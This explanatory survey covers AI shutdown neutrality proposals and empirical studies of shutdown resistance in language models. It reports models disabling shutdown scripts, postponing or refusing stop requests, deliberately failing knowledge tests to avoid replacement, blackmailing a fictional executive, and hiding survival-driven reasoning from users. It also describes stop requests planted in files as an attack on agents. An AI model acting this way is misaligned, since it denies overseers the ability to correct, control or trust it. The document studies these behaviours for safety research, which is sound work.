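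Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The reasoning fails for the tax dodger because they prefer freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but its owners still want it to collect the larger coin.

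Thornley's better reply is that real tasks rarely let agents directly choose how long they run before shutdown. A warehouse robot that followed Neutrality+ and could be shut down at any time would still plan ahead, maintain its equipment and choose efficient routes. It would perform worse only when doing the job well depended on changing its own chance of shutdown.

Those cases can still lead to large losses. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another $100. Honest work therefore yields $100 on average and theft only $3. But theft yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback. People can shut the agent down and retrain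 it to dislike stealing, but only after they notice the theft.

Cullen and colleagues agree that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test. Thorstad's criticism is well founded for grids with a delay button, but how much usefulness is lost elsewhere will remain unknown until somebody tests it on realistic work.

### What the agent must represent about its ending

DReST training requires very little understanding of shutdown. The networks in the grid experiments receive the positions of the walls, coins, button and agent, and the number of steps left. A network can earn a high reward by heading for the button about half the time and for the nearer coin otherwise. It doesn't need to represent what happens after the last step, because the training process compares the lengths of the runs.

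The language model's explanations don't suggest a deeper understanding either. The prompt asked for its answer before its reasoning. When the model chose the button, it wrote that the button gave access to the more valuable coin, and when it declined, it wrote that pressing the button would bring no immediate advantage. Neither explanation mentions having no preference about length.

Thornley's argument about deployed agents requires much more. The agent has to predict how each action would affect its chance of shutdown at each time, and what it would achieve if shut down then. It must also give some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown. If it considered early shutdown impossible under one action but not another, the two actions would have different sets of possible lengths, and neutrality gives no protection in that case. The agent's beliefs about shutdown can otherwise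 be accurate. Thornley considers this an advantage over proposals to convince an agent that nobody can shut it down, because such an agent might discover the truth.

The agent also has to distinguish shutdown from other endings, which AIXI's missing probability doesn't do. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Suppose a litter-collecting robot will receive the signal at step 5 whatever happens. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of litter or being wrecked and collecting none, an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it collects 3. Both choices count as equally long because the signal arrives at the same time, so the robot compares them by average litter collected and waits. It can therefore protect itself from cars while remaining neutral about shutdown.

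That definition also determines which forms of human control the robot will accept. If an operator cuts the power without sending the signal, this counts as an accident, like being hit by a car, and the robot may be willing to give up some reward to prevent it.

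## What current models do when told to stop

The networks trained with DReST learned to vary the length of their runs without representing what happens after the last step. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about off switches and deleted files, and they can explain what it would mean for an operator to shut them down. In tests, some nearly always stop when told to and others often carry on, and a small change in wording can change whether a model stops. This suggests that representing an ending is not enough to determine how an agent responds to it.

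### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model fetched the problems one at a time by running a command. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script.

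Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

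*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models also resisted more when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Developers usually expect models to give more weight to rules placed there.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same behaviour in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They built a close copy of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Saving its answers first counted as a failure.

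| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and complying means running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task | 100% |

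OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the task and that it was unclear which instruction took priority. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the simple warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

Compliance rose from 84% to 100% with a new prompt that both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply. Some earlier failures occurred because the model issued no command, thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. The experiment therefore can't distinguish models that misunderstood how to stop from models that put the task first. The result for the model facing replacement is more informative, because a strong wish to survive should have shown up there.

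A commenter on the post suggests instead that the models recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this reading, the clearer prompt outweighs the incentive to resist without removing it, and the incentive will matter again wherever nobody thought to write a rule. One of the authors replies that a goal taken from the prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries from conversation to conversation, because the prompt can also set limits on it. They agree about the data but disagree about whether general limits would hold or developers would have to forbid each harmful shortcut individually.

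### Interrupting ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests shutdown requests during more ordinary work than a maths quiz. It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at some point, adds a request to stop, and asks a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which confirms that the request came from a trusted operator.

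The 63,000 tests covered seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request to stop and ten interruption points per task. A model failed to comply if it postponed stopping, refused, or carried on with the work. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects), 1.4% on SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with a coding agent), and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three collections.

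The rates were much higher for several models in an earlier version without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was 47.5% for Qwen, compared with 11.7% in the main test. For Kimi K3 it was 29.1% instead of 3.9%, and for Fable 5 it was 23.0% instead of 0%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Without the check, a reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliance, but the main test put empty and malformed replies in a separate category. The share of requests after which a model clearly chose to stop is a fairer comparison:

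| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Stopped, signature check available | Stopped, no signature check | Obeyed planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

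Six of the seven models still stopped less often when they couldn't verify the request, though Fable 5's drop is smaller than it appears in the headline figures. DeepSeek stopped more often. A fifth of its replies in the main test were recorded as neither stopping nor resisting, so the more complicated procedure may have confused it.

The last column shows why some distrust of stop requests is reasonable. Biyani and colleagues hid a request to stop inside files and database results that the agent read during its task. Anyone who can edit such a file could sabotage an agent that obeys the request, so the agent should keep working here. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen obeyed none of the planted requests, but it also often ignored genuine ones from its operator.

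Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request can obey more genuine ones only by also obeying more planted ones. Fable 5 did better than that suggests. The planted requests all used the same wording, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. Fable 5 obeyed only one of them, but it complied 96% of the time when a genuine, unsigned request used that wording. Where a message appears is some evidence of who sent it, and at least one model seems able to use that evidence. Thornley's proposal to define shutdown as a particular signal depends on the same ability, since an agent can't be neutral about a signal it doesn't recognise.

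ShutdownMod records only how a model answers a request to stop after receiving it, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. A refusal also has no effect by itself. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output does something only when another program executes it, so an operator who can end that program doesn't need the model's agreement.

### The reasons models gave

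A separate model sorted the explanations in the non-compliant replies. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation was doubt about the request, at 38.6%. Most of these replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check when it was suspicious. In another 22.0%, the models prioritized the task. On SWE-chat, they prioritized the task in 25.8% of replies and expressed doubt in 20.7%. In 14.4% of the SWE-bench replies, they said the work was nearly finished, but in more than half they carried on without giving a reason.

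Doubt can't explain every case, because some models confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check. Many of the failures on SWE-chat were mild, however. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. In nearly half of the explained failures with that wording, almost all of them Qwen's, the model agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone.

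The model that sorted the explanations had no category for self-preservation. An explanation that mentioned the agent's own survival would probably have gone under "other", which held 5% to 12% of explanations. The absence of survival from the listed reasons is therefore weak evidence that it didn't motivate the models.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that training has rewarded models for finishing tasks. An interrupted coding run usually passes no tests and earns nothing, so training would favour whatever keeps the work going. Another is that models are unsure which instruction to follow or whether a request is real. The remaining explanation is that they want to continue existing. These lead to different predictions:

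| Explanation | Shutdown no longer conflicts with a task | Shutdown clearly has priority | Consequences for the agent get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to finish tasks | Complies | May still resist | No change |
| Confusion over instructions | Complies | Complies | No change |
| Wish to continue existing | Still resists | May still resist | Resists more |

The data favour the drive to finish a task as the explanation for resistance during ordinary work. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all accepted shutdown once the maths was done. In ShutdownMod, non-compliance was lowest in all three collections, between 0.3% and 1.1%, when the model was told that the task had been cancelled. An order from a human overseer produced nearly as little non-compliance in two of the collections, so authority also matters.

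*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the incentive more directly. It gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the control that was about to end a training run. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate was 1.9% when the approved procedure was available and the shortcut was forbidden, and blocking the approved procedure raised it to 17.6%. Mentioning the agent's permanent termination made no clear difference. Several of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the agent's survival, so the results are better evidence about what models do to finish tasks than about how they respond to shutdown.

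Confusion explains much of the original maths result, but not all of it. Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs after being told to comply even at the expense of its task, an instruction that is hard to misunderstand.

The evidence linking this behavior to reward is weaker than the evidence linking it to tasks. None of these experiments compared a model before and after training on task rewards. A model might keep working because it seeks reward and expects a grader to score the finished task, or only because it follows the user's first instruction too rigidly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that models with more training on human preferences expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This suggests a link to reward, but the finding only concerns what models say they prefer.

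### Evidence that some models protect themselves

The strongest evidence for a wish to continue comes from scenarios in which a person asks an agent to decide its own future. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 of these scenarios. In one, a hospital's pharmacy agent must report faults in its own dose checks, which will lead to its removal. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are far above those in ShutdownMod, partly because SurvAIval's basic scenarios combine every pressure the researchers thought might produce resistance. The definition of resistance is also broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of those cases it had handed the decision back to the human, which may be sensible.

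The comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the totals. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of runs in which the agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. A drive to finish tasks would not explain the drop. In another comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in 5% when the score had no consequences.

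Other comparisons suggest motives other than self-interest. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resistance can come from concern for the agent, the task or other people, and that different changes affect each of these concerns.

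Self-protection also appears when there is no task to finish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) had 23 models compare an installed system with a slightly better replacement, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. Most models reversed their advice to suit their role in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. As the installed system, they cited switching costs that they dismissed as the replacement. Reversal rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered one Qwen model's rate from 76.6% to 32.1%.

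Models in the replacement's role mostly agreed with a neutral evaluator, and the distortion came mainly from models in the installed system's role. This is evidence against the explanation that a model is only arguing for its assigned side, as a lawyer would. The test measures advice rather than action. A low score also isn't always a sign of good judgement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by systems with worse results.

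Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment is the best-known case of a model possibly acting from a desire to survive. Models read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many threatened to expose the affair. According to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and their replacement had exactly the same goals. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as weakly positive because the model could preserve its goal only by taking harmful action.

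Developers could also use imitation instead of reward to give a model a wish to keep running. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to imitate single answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations of up to eight turns, these models argued against being shut down. Ordinary training text contains many characters who want to live, so a model may have learned some of this wish by imitation before any reward was involved.

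### Hidden reasons and suspected tests

A model's explanation to the user can differ from its private reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, which resisted in 79 of the runs they examined. In 35 of these, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the human so in only 17. The private reasoning may not be the real cause either. Changing the situation and watching whether behaviour changes is a more reliable way to find the cause, so the comparisons between deletion and restriction deserve more weight than counts of stated reasons.

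Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In the maths experiment, 89% of Gemini's non-compliant runs after the simple warning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One author compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. Suspicion can also reduce misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

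In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in their reasoning that nearly every scenario was a test, but still resisted in 29% and 48% of the runs examined, respectively. Recognising a test therefore doesn't reliably produce good behaviour, though these models might act differently if they believed the threat.

Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using recordings of real work. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 average for a reference set of genuine conversations. These scores show how the transcripts looked to outside models after the shutdown request, and the models being tested may have given higher or lower estimates.
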